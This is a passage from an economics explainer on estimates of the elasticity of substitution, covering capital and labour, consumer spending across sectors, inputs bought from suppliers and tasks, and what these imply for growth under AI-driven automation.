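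Young assumes that shocks to capital and labour are unrelated. He calls this assumption heroic, and automation is a good reason to doubt it. The task model predicts that when a machine takes over a task, measured labour productivity rises and measured capital productivity falls, so the two shocks would be related. In his best version, the estimated shocks have a correlation of only 0.15. He also re-estimates the model with correlated shocks and gets similar results for everything else, but he holds σ fixed, so this is not an independent check on σ.

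Automation lowers capital-augmenting productivity by spreading capital over more tasks, so a fall in this productivity does not mean that machines are getting worse. Mismeasured output could also explain the fall, but Young finds this hard to believe. At σ = 0.5, TFP would have had to grow by 1.2% a year from 2004 to 2021, rather than the recorded 0.3%, for neither kind of productivity to fall.

Jones and Tonetti find the same pattern over a longer period. In private business from 1950 to 2023, capital-augmenting productivity fell by 1.0% a year while labour-augmenting productivity rose. Their calculation depends little on σ because income shares were fairly stable, just as the 3-point lead in the example works for almost any σ. Capital-augmenting productivity growth varied widely by industry, rising 9.5% a year in computer manufacturing and falling 1.7% a year in retail trade.

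### Machine prices in different countries

Evidence also comes from differences between countries. In 2014 Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman compared the fall in the price of investment goods, such as machinery, with the change in labour's share of income across countries. They estimated an elasticity of about 1.25, which would mean that cheaper investment goods had contributed to the worldwide decline in labour's share.

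If labour starts with 65% of income and machines become 10% cheaper relative to wages, an elasticity of 1.25 implies that labour's share falls by about 0.6 percentage points. With an elasticity of 0.5, it rises by a little over one point. Cheaper machines could therefore explain the decline in labour's share if the elasticity is 1.25, but not if it is 0.5.

Technology is again a weakness, because Karabarbounis and Neiman don't control for biased progress, as Oberfield and Raval point out. If the countries where machinery became much cheaper were also the ones where firms automated more tasks or moved labour-intensive work abroad, those changes would appear in the regression as substitution. Marc Nerlove warned in 1967 that efficiency, product prices and wages may all be related across countries, which can push the estimate up. Consistent with this warning, Gechert and colleagues find in the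 wider literature that, other things equal, estimates based on differences between industries are about 0.2 lower than those based on differences between countries or states.

### From single plants to all of manufacturing

Wages differ from place to place within a country, while machines cost much the same everywhere. Oberfield and Raval use these wage differences to estimate how far American factories replace workers with machines where labour is expensive. They compare plants at one date, so they do not need to assume how technology changed over time. Local wage differences also tend to last, so plants have had time to adjust to them, and the estimate is closer to a long-run elasticity.

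The elasticity for an economy can differ from the elasticity for a single plant. In 1955 Hendrik Houthakker showed that an economy can have an elasticity of one even if every plant uses capital and labour in fixed proportions. When wages rise, labour-intensive goods become more expensive, so customers buy more from capital-intensive plants. The economy then uses more capital per worker even though no plant has changed its methods.

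In the simplest version of their model, Oberfield and Raval combine both kinds of adjustment in one formula:

aggregate σ = (1 − χ)·(plant σ) + χ·ε

Here ε is the elasticity of demand, or how strongly customers react when one plant raises its price relative to others. The index χ measures how much plants differ in their use of capital. It is zero if capital has the same share of costs in every plant, and one if some plants use only capital and the others only labour. It equals the size-weighted variance of plants' capital shares divided by α(1 − α), where α is capital's share of capital and labour costs across all plants.

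If half of an economy's production costs arise in plants with a capital share of 25% and half in plants with a capital share of 45%, the overall share is 35%, the variance is 0.01, and χ is 0.01/(0.35 × 0.65), or about 0.044. With a plant elasticity of 0.5 and an ε of 4, the aggregate elasticity is 0.956 × 0.5 + 0.044 × 4, or about 0.65. Shifts between plants account for more than a quarter of the aggregate elasticity, even though the plants' capital shares do not differ very much.

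The 2014 draft of Oberfield and Raval's *Micro Data and Macro Technology* uses the US Census of Manufactures, which covers more than 180,000 plants in each census year. It estimates that in 1987 the average plant elasticity was about 0.5 and the aggregate elasticity was 0.7. The published version (2021) puts the aggregate elasticity between 0.5 and 0.7, depending on the model used to interpret the data. It also finds a slight decline since the 1970s, whereas the draft reported a slight rise.

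Labour's share of income in American manufacturing fell by more than 15 percentage points over several decades. Cheaper capital can't explain the fall if the elasticity is 0.7, because it would have raised labour's share. The draft attributes about a sixth of the decline to slow wage growth and most of the rest to technological change within industries, defined broadly enough to include automation and offshoring.

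The plant evidence is probably the best available on how firms respond to relative prices, but it covers only manufacturing. Wages may be higher in some places because workers there are more skilled, in which case the true price of labour differs less than wages do. The formula also describes responses to small price changes with existing plants and methods, so it leaves out new technology that high wages might encourage firms to develop.

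The draft applies the same method to other countries and finds elasticities of 0.81 for Chile, 0.84 for Colombia and 1.15 for India. Capital shares vary more from plant to plant in these countries, so a rise in wages shifts more business between plants. The aggregate elasticity can therefore exceed one even if machines and workers are complements within the typical plant.

### Combining thousands of estimates

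Literature reviews agree that the elasticity is probably below one. Chirinko's 2008 review put it between 0.4 and 0.6. In 2020 Michael Knoblach, Martin Roessler and Patrick Zwerschke combined 2,419 estimates from 77 studies of the American economy. According to Young's summary, their mean for the whole economy is 0.54, and plausible values run from 0.45 to 0.87 after they correct for biases in particular methods.

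Gechert and colleagues assembled a larger collection of 3,186 estimates from 121 published studies, covering many countries. The average is 0.9 when each study is weighted equally. An economist might consider this close enough to one to justify a Cobb-Douglas production function, but Gechert and colleagues argue that selective reporting has inflated the average.

A negative elasticity of substitution between capital and labour makes little sense, so a researcher who gets one will suspect a mistake and try another specification. An estimate that is too high by the same amount may look plausible. If researchers discard estimates that are too low but keep those that are too high, the published average will be too high. This publication bias can arise even when each researcher's decision is sensible.

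The size of the bias depends on how imprecise the estimates are. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.5 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.5. The average reported estimate is 0.5 if researchers report every result, 0.64 if they leave out the negative ones, and about 1.25 if they report only positive estimates that differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. With a standard error of 0.1, almost every estimate would be positive and significant, so the average would stay very close to 0.5 in all three cases.

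Without publication bias, imprecise estimates should be more scattered than precise ones but not higher on average. Gechert and colleagues test this with a regression:

reported estimate = σ₀ + γ × standard error

The coefficient γ measures the bias, and σ₀ is the elasticity that a perfectly precise study would report on average. The estimated values are γ = 0.88 and σ₀ = 0.49. Estimates with a standard error of 0.1 therefore average 0.58, and those with a standard error of 0.5 average 0.93. Four methods that do not assume a linear relationship give corrected averages between 0.43 and 0.55.

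The number of estimates also jumps at the conventional threshold for statistical significance, where an estimate is 1.96 times its standard error. In a narrow band around the threshold, about 30 estimates fall above it and 9 below. Chance alone should put roughly equal numbers on each side.

Correcting for publication bias lowers the average elasticity from 0.9 to about 0.5. Whether it falls further, to 0.3, depends on which methods one trusts. Gechert and colleagues record 71 features of the studies and estimate how these affect the results by averaging over many possible regressions. Using differences between industries instead of countries and including the equation for capital are enough to bring the average down to 0.3. Studies that use only the wage equation for labour report elasticities about 0.28 higher than studies that use the equation for capital. Studies that estimate the equations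 for both inputs together get results close to those from the capital equation.

Gechert and colleagues also calculate what a study would find if it used their preferred method in every respect, and then change one feature at a time.

| Method | Elasticity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred method | 0.30 | −0.01 to 0.60 |
| Differences between countries | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.81 |
| Quarterly data | 0.42 | 0.08 to 0.76 |
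| Input equations without the production function | 0.35 | 0.07 to 0.64 |
| Short-run elasticity | −0.11 | −0.38 to 0.15 |
| Output and capital net of depreciation | −0.02 | −0.30 to 0.25 |

All these intervals exclude one, but they include a wide range of values below it. The preferred interval contains both zero and Chirinko's whole range. The negative short-run value shows that adding and subtracting average effects can produce an elasticity that makes no economic sense.

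### Objections to the correction

The correction for publication bias has drawn objections, some from the paper's referees. One is that the elasticity is sometimes a ratio or another transformation of the number a study estimates, and such elasticities can be asymmetrically distributed even without selective reporting. Gechert and colleagues respond by keeping only the 2,316 estimates that come directly from a regression, and the corrected average is still between 0.43 and 0.49.

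A more serious objection is that some methods may produce estimates that are both higher and less precise. High estimates would then tend to have large standard errors even if researchers published everything. Gechert and colleagues address this by using only the variation in standard errors that comes from sample size, which gives a corrected average of 0.28. This assumes that sample size is otherwise unrelated to the size of the estimate. A separate method based on the distribution of significance levels gives 0.42, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.74. Both methods put the average below one, but its value depends on the method used.

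Researchers might also select results by comparing them with a benchmark other than zero, such as the Cobb-Douglas value of one. Gechert and colleagues find that estimates just consistent with one outnumber those just significantly below it. But the test uses only 7 to 12 estimates, so it is weak evidence of a preference for Cobb-Douglas.

Economists cite different numbers from the paper. Young cites 0.5, the average corrected for publication bias, while Jones and Tonetti cite 0.3, which also depends on the choice of methods. The 0.5 is the safer summary of the literature. Gechert and colleagues say that a meta-analysis can only correct problems that at least one earlier study has dealt with. Averaging the studies won't remove the error if they all misjudge how technology changed.

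Their search ended in August 2018, so the collection contains neither Young's study nor the published version of Oberfield and Raval's. Using different data and assumptions, Young estimates roughly 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval estimate roughly 0.5 to 0.7. These results make a value of around 0.5 more convincing for the United States than 0.3 or 0.9. That value is only an upper limit for the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

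The elasticity may also change over time. Gechert and colleagues find that estimates rise by about 0.004 with each more recent year of data, and they calculate that at this pace they would reach the Cobb-Douglas value of 1 in about 175 years. Feder and Antonelli (2026), in *Directed technological change, factor adjustment, and GDP*, allow the elasticity to vary over time in their growth accounts for 32 OECD countries.

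### Why some estimates are above one

Estimates above one make up 21% of Gechert and colleagues' collection, and some of them have been influential. Thomas Piketty's work on inequality puts the elasticity between 1.3 and 1.6. Oberfield and Raval say that neither Piketty nor Karabarbounis and Neiman control for biased technical change. When automation raises capital's share while machines are getting cheaper, a regression that omits automation overestimates the elasticity.

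Profits can have the same effect. A firm with market power charges a mark-up over its costs, and the resulting profit is not a payment for labour or for the use of machines. Yet many studies calculate capital income as everything left after paying workers. Suppose that wages are initially 65% of output, capital costs are 35% and there is no pure profit. Later, wages are 60%, capital costs 30% and profits 10%, and machines have become 20% cheaper relative to labour. If progress is neutral, the share equation gives an elasticity of 0.67, because the true ratio of capital costs to wages has fallen. Counting profits as capital income makes capital's share appear to rise from 35% to 40%, and the same equation then gives 1.96.

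Accounting rules also affect capital income. American statisticians once treated spending on software and other intellectual property as a running cost, but now count much of it as investment. This adds the spending to both output and capital income but leaves wages unchanged, so capital's measured share rises as firms spend more on software. Young cites work by Dongya Koh, Raül Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Yu Zheng that attributes the apparent stability of income shares in older American data to the earlier treatment. A change in the national accounts can therefore change the estimated elasticity even if the firms and workers are the same.

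Housing is a particular problem for estimates based on national wealth, such as Piketty's. When house prices and rents rise, the measured value of capital and the income from it both rise. In a regression, this looks like evidence that capital can grow without its return falling much, which implies an elasticity above one. But the increase doesn't involve replacing workers with machines, and much of it may come from higher land prices.

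Piketty's argument also concerns income after depreciation. Part of what machines produce goes to replacing them as they wear out. As machines accumulate, each extra one adds less output, so replacement takes up a larger share of the gain. The net elasticity is therefore lower than the gross elasticity that studies usually report. Gechert and colleagues find a difference of about 0.4, although few studies estimate the net elasticity. A gross elasticity slightly above one could therefore correspond to a net elasticity well below one.

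Some high estimates may be right for the kind of capital they cover. Jerbashian, in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, separates information technology and intellectual property from traditional capital in a group of European countries. He finds that information technology and intellectual property together substitute for labour, with an elasticity above one, while traditional capital complements it. A single elasticity for all capital would then average two quite different relationships, and it could rise as computers and software make up more of firms' capital.

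## Estimates for sectors and for inputs bought from suppliers

The elasticity between capital and labour describes how firms choose to make things, but growth in the whole economy depends partly on how customers respond to changes in prices. When one industry's products become much cheaper than another's, people may buy a lot more of them, or buy a little more and spend the savings elsewhere.

### The Baumol effect

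In 1967 William Baumol described an economy with two sectors, a progressive one that keeps adopting new technology and a stagnant one that relies on labour alone. Both have to pay similar wages to keep their workers. As productivity rises in the progressive sector, wages rise in both, and the stagnant sector has to charge more because its workers produce no more than before. If customers keep buying its products anyway, a growing share of spending and employment goes to the stagnant sector, and total growth slows. Economists call this the Baumol effect, or Baumol's cost disease.

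Whether it happens depends on σ, because the rule that links prices to income shares also applies to consumers' spending. If people with CES preferences buy goods (G) and services (S) at prices p_G and p_S, then

spending on services / spending on goods = constant·(p_S/p_G)^(1−σ)

Services that keep getting dearer therefore take a growing share of spending only if σ is below one.

Ngai and Pissarides (2004), in *Structural Change in a Multi-Sector Model of Growth*, which the *American Economic Review* published in 2007, connect these prices to productivity. If every sector uses the same mix of capital and labour and differs only in how fast its productivity grows, a sector's relative price falls exactly as fast as its relative productivity rises. Therefore

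growth of spending on S relative to G = (1 − σ)·(productivity growth in G − productivity growth in S)

Relative employment in consumer industries follows the same equation. With σ below one, workers move to the sector where productivity grows more slowly.

For example, if productivity grows by 3% a year in goods and not at all in services, the relative price of services rises 4.4-fold in 50 years and 19-fold in 100. Total growth is the average of the two sectors' productivity growth, weighted by their shares of spending. If spending is split equally at the start, total growth therefore starts at 1.5% a year, whatever the value of σ.

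| σ | Goods' share of spending after 50 years | Total growth after 50 years | Goods' share after 100 years | Total growth after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 0.6% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 1.0% | 19% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 1.5% | 50% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 81% | 2.4% | 95% | 2.9% |

At σ = 0.5, people consume about twice as many goods per unit of services after 50 years as at the start, but they spend a much smaller share of their money on goods. At σ = 2, growth speeds up but can't exceed the faster sector's 3%. Nordhaus likewise argues that, with information technology, easy substitution by consumers can raise growth to the rate of the fastest sector but can't make it accelerate without limit.

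Baumol, whose model left out capital, thought that total growth would keep falling towards that of the stagnant sector. Ngai and Pissarides add capital, assume that manufacturing produces all machines, and find that output measured in manufactured goods can grow at a constant rate while workers move into services. But households also buy services, which keep getting more expensive relative to manufactured goods, so when σ is below one, average productivity growth across everything households consume still declines.

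The theory requires only that the elasticity be below one. Ngai and Pissarides cite a 1983 study by Irving Kravis, Alan Heston and Robert Summers, who found that the sectors' shares of real consumption change much less over time than their shares of spending. If the elasticity is σ, a 1% change in relative prices changes relative quantities by σ percent and relative spending by 1 − σ percent. So if quantities change less than spending, σ must be below 0.5, provided that only prices affect what people buy.

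### Nordhaus's evidence from American industries

Nordhaus (2008), in *Baumol's Diseases*, compared productivity growth across American industries from 1948 to 2001 to see whether the stagnant ones had rising prices, falling real output and a rising share of total spending.

Industries with slow productivity growth clearly had rising relative prices and declining relative real output. Customers bought relatively less of what became more expensive, which would happen at any elasticity of substitution (σ) above zero, so these results can't distinguish an elasticity of 0.5 from one of 1.5.

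The evidence on σ comes from nominal output, which is an industry's output valued at current prices. If lower costs lead to equally lower prices, an industry whose productivity grows one percentage point faster than another's has nominal output that grows σ − 1 points faster. A negative relationship between productivity growth and nominal output growth therefore means that σ is below one. Nordhaus found a negative relationship, but he later described it as "only marginally statistically significant". His data lean towards complements without firmly ruling out an elasticity of one. (He later made a similar comparison using consumer spending, as one of his tests for an approaching singularity.)

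Errors in the data could have hidden a stronger relationship. The output of a school or a bank is hard to measure, and random errors in productivity growth, like those in rental prices, flatten the fitted line, which here makes σ look closer to one than it is.

Rising incomes create the opposite problem. As people get richer, they may spend a larger share of their money on healthcare, education and restaurant meals even if prices don't change. Many of these services are stagnant, so the stagnant sectors' share of spending would rise even if σ were 1 or slightly higher. An economist who ignored the effect of income would then underestimate σ.

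*Balanced Growth with Structural Change* (2004), an earlier draft of Ngai and Pissarides's work, uses a theory based only on prices. It reproduces the American shift from manufacturing to services fairly well, but predicts a slower decline of agriculture than took place. Ngai and Pissarides suggest that the theory may be missing an income elasticity below one for food, meaning that when people's incomes rise by 1%, they buy less than 1% more food.

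### Final spending or value added

Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2013), in *Two Perspectives on Preferences and Structural Transformation*, estimated price and income effects together for the United States from 1947 to 2010. They divided consumption into agriculture, manufacturing and services and used the utility function

u = [Σ ω_i^(1/σ)·(c_i + b_i)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here c_i is consumption from sector i, ω_i is its weight, and the constants b_i produce the income effects. A negative b for agriculture acts like a minimum amount of food that people must buy first. A positive b for services acts as if every household already had some services, so poor households buy few and richer ones buy many more. If all the constants are zero, only prices affect how people divide their spending.

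Estimates of σ between sectors depend heavily on whether economists define the sectors by final spending or by value added. With final spending, the whole price of a cotton shirt counts as manufacturing. With value added, the farmer's cotton counts as agriculture, the factory's work as manufacturing and the shop's work as services. For the same purchases, Herrendorf and colleagues estimate σ at 0.85 with final spending and 0.002 with value added.

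They explain this using food as an example. In final spending, groceries belong to agriculture and restaurant meals to services. People can easily eat at home instead of going out, so the two categories appear to substitute for each other. In value added, the ingredients of both meals count as agriculture. A family that switches from restaurants to home cooking still uses farm produce, so most of the switch doesn't show up as substitution between sectors.

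The raw value-added data suggest a low elasticity. The price of services rose substantially relative to that of manufacturing, but the relative quantities hardly changed in more than sixty years. People do substitute one purchase for another, but mostly within these broad categories, so an elasticity between the categories doesn't capture it. For example, someone can go to the cinema instead of a football match, but both are services that involve a building and the work of performers.

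The two methods also lead to different explanations of why spending shifted. When the model is estimated on final spending, income growth reproduces most of the shift even with prices held at their 1947 level. Price changes alone would have moved spending in the opposite direction. When the model is estimated on value added, prices matter much more, although neither prices nor incomes explain the whole change.

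Herrendorf and colleagues warn against estimating preferences from final spending and then using them in a model where each sector produces value added. The earlier formula for infinitely productive machines shows how costly this mistake could be. If a sector with a third of total costs becomes infinitely productive, and freed workers don't move elsewhere, output rises about tenfold at σ = 0.85 and by less than 0.1% at σ = 0.002. (This leaves out income effects. When the constants b_i are not zero, σ is also no longer exactly the elasticity of substitution between two categories.)

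### Income effects that do not fade

In the utility function above, income effects become weaker as people get richer, because a fixed minimum amount of food matters less and less to them. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2020), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, find that income continues to affect the composition of spending even in rich countries. They use a version of CES in which the effect never fades:

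log(spending on i / spending on manufactures) = constant + (1 − σ)·log(relative price of i) + (1 − σ)·(e_i − 1)·log(real consumption)

The number e_i measures how strongly demand for sector i responds to income, and it is 1 for manufacturing. A sector with a higher value gains spending as people get richer, even if relative prices stay the same.

Comin and colleagues base one set of estimates on a survey of American households between 1999 and 2010. At any given time, rich and poor families in the same region face similar prices, so differences in what they buy help isolate the effect of income. Price effects are harder to isolate because a local surge in demand can push up local prices. The researchers therefore use prices in other regions to predict the prices each household faces.

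Across six versions of the household regression, σ lies between 0.20 and 0.33. Spending on services responds strongly to income. The simplest version implies that, at constant prices, a 10% rise in real consumption raises spending on services by nearly 5% and lowers spending on food at home by about 5%, both relative to manufactures.

Another set of estimates, based on employment since the Second World War in 39 countries from Ghana and India to the United States, gives a σ of 0.57, or 0.50 after controlling for trade. Controlling for trade matters because a country that exports manufactured goods employs some factory workers to serve foreign customers.

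| Estimate | Data | σ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herrendorf and colleagues | United States, final spending | 0.85 | 0.73 to 0.97 |
| Herrendorf and colleagues | United States, value added | 0.002 | close to zero |
| Comin and colleagues | American households | 0.20 to 0.33 | all below 0.45 |
| Comin and colleagues | 39 countries | 0.50 | 0.26 to 0.71 |
| Comin and colleagues | OECD countries only | 0.35 | 0.03 to 0.55 |
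| Comin and colleagues | Other countries only | 0.48 | 0.34 to 0.75 |

*The country estimates include controls for trade. The intervals for the first row and the household row are calculated from the published standard errors.*

The definition of sectors can't account for all the differences, because the household survey also measures final spending and its elasticities are far below 0.85. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how each model handles income. Prices and incomes both rose for decades in the American national accounts, so changing the assumed income effect changes how much of the shift is attributed to prices. Household data have the advantage that incomes differ widely between families at the same time. The cross-country estimates have more variation in both prices and incomes, but they assume that changes in tastes are unrelated to either.

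Every estimate in the table is below one, which supports the direction of the Baumol effect. But price effects seem to matter less than income effects. Comin and colleagues attribute over 73% of the shift in employment within countries to income effects. Price effects account for only 2% of the changes their model predicts for agriculture relative to manufacturing, and 27% for services relative to manufacturing.

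This weakens a standard illustration of complements. Trammell and Korinek used the falling share of income spent on food as an example of what happens when a poor substitute for other goods becomes plentiful. The share may instead have fallen mostly because people who are already well fed spend extra income on other things.

Income effects can also create a bottleneck even when σ is not low. If people want more personal care, live performance or teaching as they get richer, and machines don't get better at providing these, spending will shift towards them even at σ = 1. In the model of Comin and colleagues, long-run growth depends on how strongly demand for each sector responds to income as well as on how fast its productivity grows. An estimate of σ alone would understate how much a sector with slow productivity growth holds back overall growth when people want more of its services as they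 get richer.

### Inputs bought from suppliers

Economists estimate substitution between the inputs that firms buy separately from substitution between the things that consumers buy. Substitution between firms' inputs depends on designs and production methods. For example, a family can spend less on clothes and more on restaurants, but a car factory can't replace engines with seats.

*How Important Are Sectoral Shocks?* (Atalay, 2017) uses data on the prices and quantities of inputs that American industries buy from each other. As with income shares, if an industry spends a larger share of its costs on an input when that input becomes more expensive, its inputs are complements. Atalay found that products from different industries are complements for the industries that use them.

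When firms can't easily replace an input, trouble in the industry that makes it also reduces output among its customers. Many industries then decline together, even if the problem began in only one. An economist who assumes an elasticity of one underestimates this effect and is more likely to look for an economy-wide cause of booms and recessions. Treating inputs as complements, Atalay attributes at least half of the fluctuations in total output to events in particular industries.

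Prices and demand can move together here as well. If a new design requires more electronics in every car, the price of electronics and their share of costs may both rise, which would look like complementarity. The online appendix to *How Important Are Sectoral Shocks?* therefore uses differences in the prices that individual plants pay for materials to estimate how far a plant replaces materials with labour and capital. It then applies the method of Oberfield and Raval to turn these plant-level estimates into estimates for whole industries.

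Atalay's main estimates, like most in this literature, give all industries the same elasticity. When economists let it vary by industry, most American industries still seem to have difficulty replacing one purchased input with another, but some have elasticities above one. An average across industries can hide the fact that a few adapt easily and others hardly adapt.

### The 2011 earthquake in Japan

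Natural disasters offer unusually clean evidence because they interrupt supplies for reasons unrelated to customers' demand or technology. The Tōhoku earthquake and tsunami of March 2011 stopped many Japanese factories from shipping parts abroad. In *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks* (2014), an early version of a study published in 2019, Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai Nayar tracked US firms that depended on those parts, especially the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies.

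In the following months, these subsidiaries' output fell roughly one for one with their imports. This is close to what would happen if the firms needed parts in fixed proportions (σ = 0).

A fall of this size is strong evidence because even a fairly low elasticity would have protected the firms much better. Suppose that imported parts make up 10% of a firm's costs, deliveries fall by 20%, and the firm keeps all its other inputs. The CES formula gives these losses:

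| σ | Fall in output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 2.4% |
| 0.05 | 10% |
| 0 | 20% |

The losses at σ = 1 and σ = 0.5 are almost the same, so a small disruption would barely distinguish these two values. Only an elasticity very near zero produces a fall in output as large as the fall in deliveries. At such a low elasticity, a shortage of one part can stop production of the whole product, even if the part makes up only a small share of costs.

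Boehm and colleagues chose firms that relied heavily on Japanese suppliers. A subsidiary often uses parts that its parent company designed for one product, and there may be no other supplier. A typical American firm buying ordinary steel or packaging would probably have found replacements sooner.

### Why substitution is easier over years than over months

A factory that runs short of a part can use its stock, pay for faster delivery or look for another supplier, but it usually can't change the product quickly. A new supplier has to make tools and pass quality tests, and a different part may require changes to several others. Contracts with existing suppliers also take time to run out. These obstacles are much smaller if the firm has several years to adjust.

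Even without any change in the firm's long-run options, the measured elasticity can grow from almost nothing to more than one. Suppose that every product needs its inputs in fixed proportions until the firm redesigns it, that firms redesign a fifth of their remaining old products each year, and that each new design fully adjusts to current prices with an elasticity of 1.5. After a lasting change in prices, an economist would measure

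elasticity after t years = 1.5·(1 − 0.8^t)

The elasticity of substitution is zero at first, 0.3 after one year, 0.5 after two, 1.0 after five and 1.3 after ten. The same firms' inputs would look like strong complements in monthly data and like substitutes in data covering a decade.

Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between inputs tend to be higher over longer periods. Those based on the months after a disaster are near zero, and Atalay's, from annual data, are well below one. Over several years, estimates of substitution between broad groups of materials, such as metals, plastics and wood products, have been above one. These estimates come from different firms and countries, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of time alone, but it suggests that firms have many more options when they can change what they make and how they make it.

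Substitution also depends on how long firms expect a price change to last. After the earthquake, firms had good reason to expect that most Japanese suppliers would recover. Redesigning a car to avoid a part that would be available again in six months would have wasted money. A permanent shortage of that part would have led to more redesign, perhaps even within the first year.

### What these estimates imply for automation

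Consumers' choices between sectors matter for automation when machines make a whole industry's products cheaper. If AI made legal services almost free, consumers' elasticity of substitution between legal services and everything else would help determine how much more legal work they wanted and where the rest of their money went. But it would not show whether drafting a contract and arguing in court are complements within a law firm.

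Estimates based on value added are the right ones for models that treat each industry as contributing its own part of a finished product. Automating shops, for example, lowers the shop's contribution to the price of a shirt but does not directly change the cost of cotton. However, the estimate of almost zero (σ = 0.002) comes from very broad sectors. Much of the useful substitution could take place within services, where a patient might use an automated diagnosis instead of visiting a clinic. Using the same estimate for hundreds of narrow industries would rule out this possibility by assumption.

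Supply-chain estimates are closer to the technical relationship between tasks. When a company hires an outside accountant instead of employing one, the same task becomes a purchased input. But most of the evidence concerns physical materials and parts, and it isn't obvious that software or written advice, which doesn't have to fit physically into a product, behaves the same way.

The earthquake also differs from automation in that it made one input scarce, whereas AI makes some inputs abundant. But if inputs must be used in fixed proportions, a shortage of one reduces output immediately and a surplus of another adds nothing. So the evidence from 2011 supports the view that a sudden supply of cheap cognitive work would raise output very little if firms kept their existing products and methods.

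Firms would have a strong reason to change those methods if they expected cognitive work to remain cheap. The low estimates from disasters would then become a poor guide over several years, although economists disagree about whether the long-run elasticities of past inputs apply to AI. Households might adjust more slowly or in a different direction. If they spent their extra income mainly on services that people still provide, the economy could become more dependent on human work even as firms got better at replacing it.

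## Estimates for tasks and occupations

The task model has separate elasticities for substitution within and between tasks. The within-task elasticity measures how easily machines can replace people at a single task, such as welding in a car factory. The cross-task elasticity measures how far more output from one task can make up for less output from another. Extra welding, for example, can't make up for missing paint. The bottleneck argument depends on the cross-task elasticity, and economists have far fewer estimates of it than of the elasticity between capital and labour.

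### People and machines at the same task

Most task models treat people and machines as perfect substitutes within a task. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, defends this assumption for narrowly defined tasks, since a welding robot can do all of the welding that a person did. He allows for two kinds of exception. Some machines need people to work with them, like the women and children who tended the spinning machines that replaced skilled artisans, and some customers would rather deal with a person.

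The effect of cheaper machines on jobs depends on which of the two elasticities is larger. When welding machines get cheaper, the factory uses fewer welders for each weld. But welding also becomes cheaper relative to other tasks, so the factory has a reason to use somewhat more of it. If machines account for half the cost of welding and become 10% cheaper, the number of welders changes by about

0.5 × 10% × (cross-task elasticity − within-task elasticity)

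provided that the factory's output and overall costs stay the same. With a within-task elasticity of 2 and a cross-task elasticity of 0.3, the factory employs 8.5% fewer welders. With the two values swapped, it would employ 8.5% more.

### What aggregate data can measure

Data on total capital and labour reflect both kinds of substitution. Oberfield and Raval's formula for combining plants works for tasks too, because the mathematics is the same:

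capital–labour elasticity = (1 − χ)·(within-task elasticity) + χ·(cross-task elasticity)

Here χ measures how much tasks differ in their use of machines. If every task uses the same mix of people and machines, χ is zero. A rise in wages then makes all tasks dearer by the same percentage, so firms have no reason to shift between them. If people do some tasks entirely by themselves and machines do all the others, χ is one. Quite different economies can have the same capital–labour elasticity:

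| Within-task elasticity | Cross-task elasticity | χ | Capital–labour elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The formula breaks down when people and machines are perfect substitutes, because the within-task elasticity is then infinite while 1 − χ is zero. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks at work*, give the version for this case:

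capital–labour elasticity = cross-task elasticity + (% rise in machines' task share when wages rise 1%) / (labour's income share)

Machines' task share is the combined weight of the tasks that machines do. It rises with wages because people and machines can do some tasks at almost the same cost, so a small wage rise leads firms to switch those tasks to machines. Suppose labour receives 60% of income and a 1% wage rise increases machines' task share by 0.12%. The second term is then 0.2, and a cross-task elasticity of 0.3 gives a capital–labour elasticity of 0.5.

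The size of the second term depends on how sharply machines' advantage over workers varies from task to task. A small rise in wages shifts many tasks from workers to machines if the advantage changes gradually, but hardly any if machines are very good at some tasks and very bad at the rest. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a case in which the capital–labour elasticity is exactly one for any cross-task elasticity between zero and one. Such an economy would look Cobb-Douglas in the aggregate data even if its tasks were very strong complements.

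In their study of the American labour market, Acemoglu and colleagues assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks. But they estimate an average elasticity of 2 between workers with college degrees and those with postgraduate degrees, two groups that compete for many of the same tasks. Between college graduates and people who did not finish high school, the average is 0.95.

Acemoglu and colleagues point out that an estimate from aggregate data equals the cross-task elasticity only if firms do not move tasks between people and machines during the period. This may be roughly true for a few months after a sudden rise in wages, because factories still have the same machines. But they also still have the same product designs, so the estimate would be of the short-run cross-task elasticity. Over ten years, factories can change their designs, but they can also automate more tasks,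 so it is hard to find a period in which aggregate data would isolate the long-run cross-task elasticity.

### Capital–labour estimates as an upper bound

Jones and Tonetti get around this problem by putting an upper limit on the cross-task elasticity. Higher wages can only encourage firms to move tasks from people to machines, so the second term in the formula above cannot be negative, and the cross-task elasticity cannot exceed the capital–labour elasticity. They cite capital–labour estimates between 0.3 and 0.7 and choose 0.3 for the cross-task elasticity.

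The argument holds only if machines replace people within a task at least as easily as one task replaces another. Jones and Tonetti's model guarantees this by assuming perfect substitution within tasks. In the more general formula, the capital–labour elasticity lies between the within-task and cross-task elasticities, so it is an upper bound on the cross-task elasticity only if the within-task elasticity is the larger of the two. In the last row of the table, the bound fails because the capital–labour elasticity is 0.5 and the cross-task elasticity is 0.8. This might happen in an economy where most machines are tools that need an operator, such as cranes.

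To serve as an upper bound on the cross-task elasticity, the capital–labour estimate also has to be accurate and cover a long enough period. Errors in measured rental prices bias many estimates towards zero, which may make them too low to be valid bounds. A short-run capital–labour elasticity can't provide an upper bound on a cross-task elasticity that grows as firms redesign their products.

Even a valid upper bound leaves a wide range. If the capital–labour elasticity is 0.5, the cross-task elasticity could be anywhere from zero to 0.5. A value of 0.3 would leave 0.2 for the movement of tasks from people to machines, which seems reasonable. But Gechert and colleagues' preferred method also gives 0.3 for the capital–labour elasticity. If they are right, the cross-task elasticity should be below 0.3, because a value of 0.3 would leave no room for firms to automate tasks in response to higher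 wages, which is central to Jones and Tonetti's model. Jones and Tonetti's choice of 0.3 for the cross-task elasticity makes more sense if the capital–labour elasticity is near 0.5.

### Occupations in Europe

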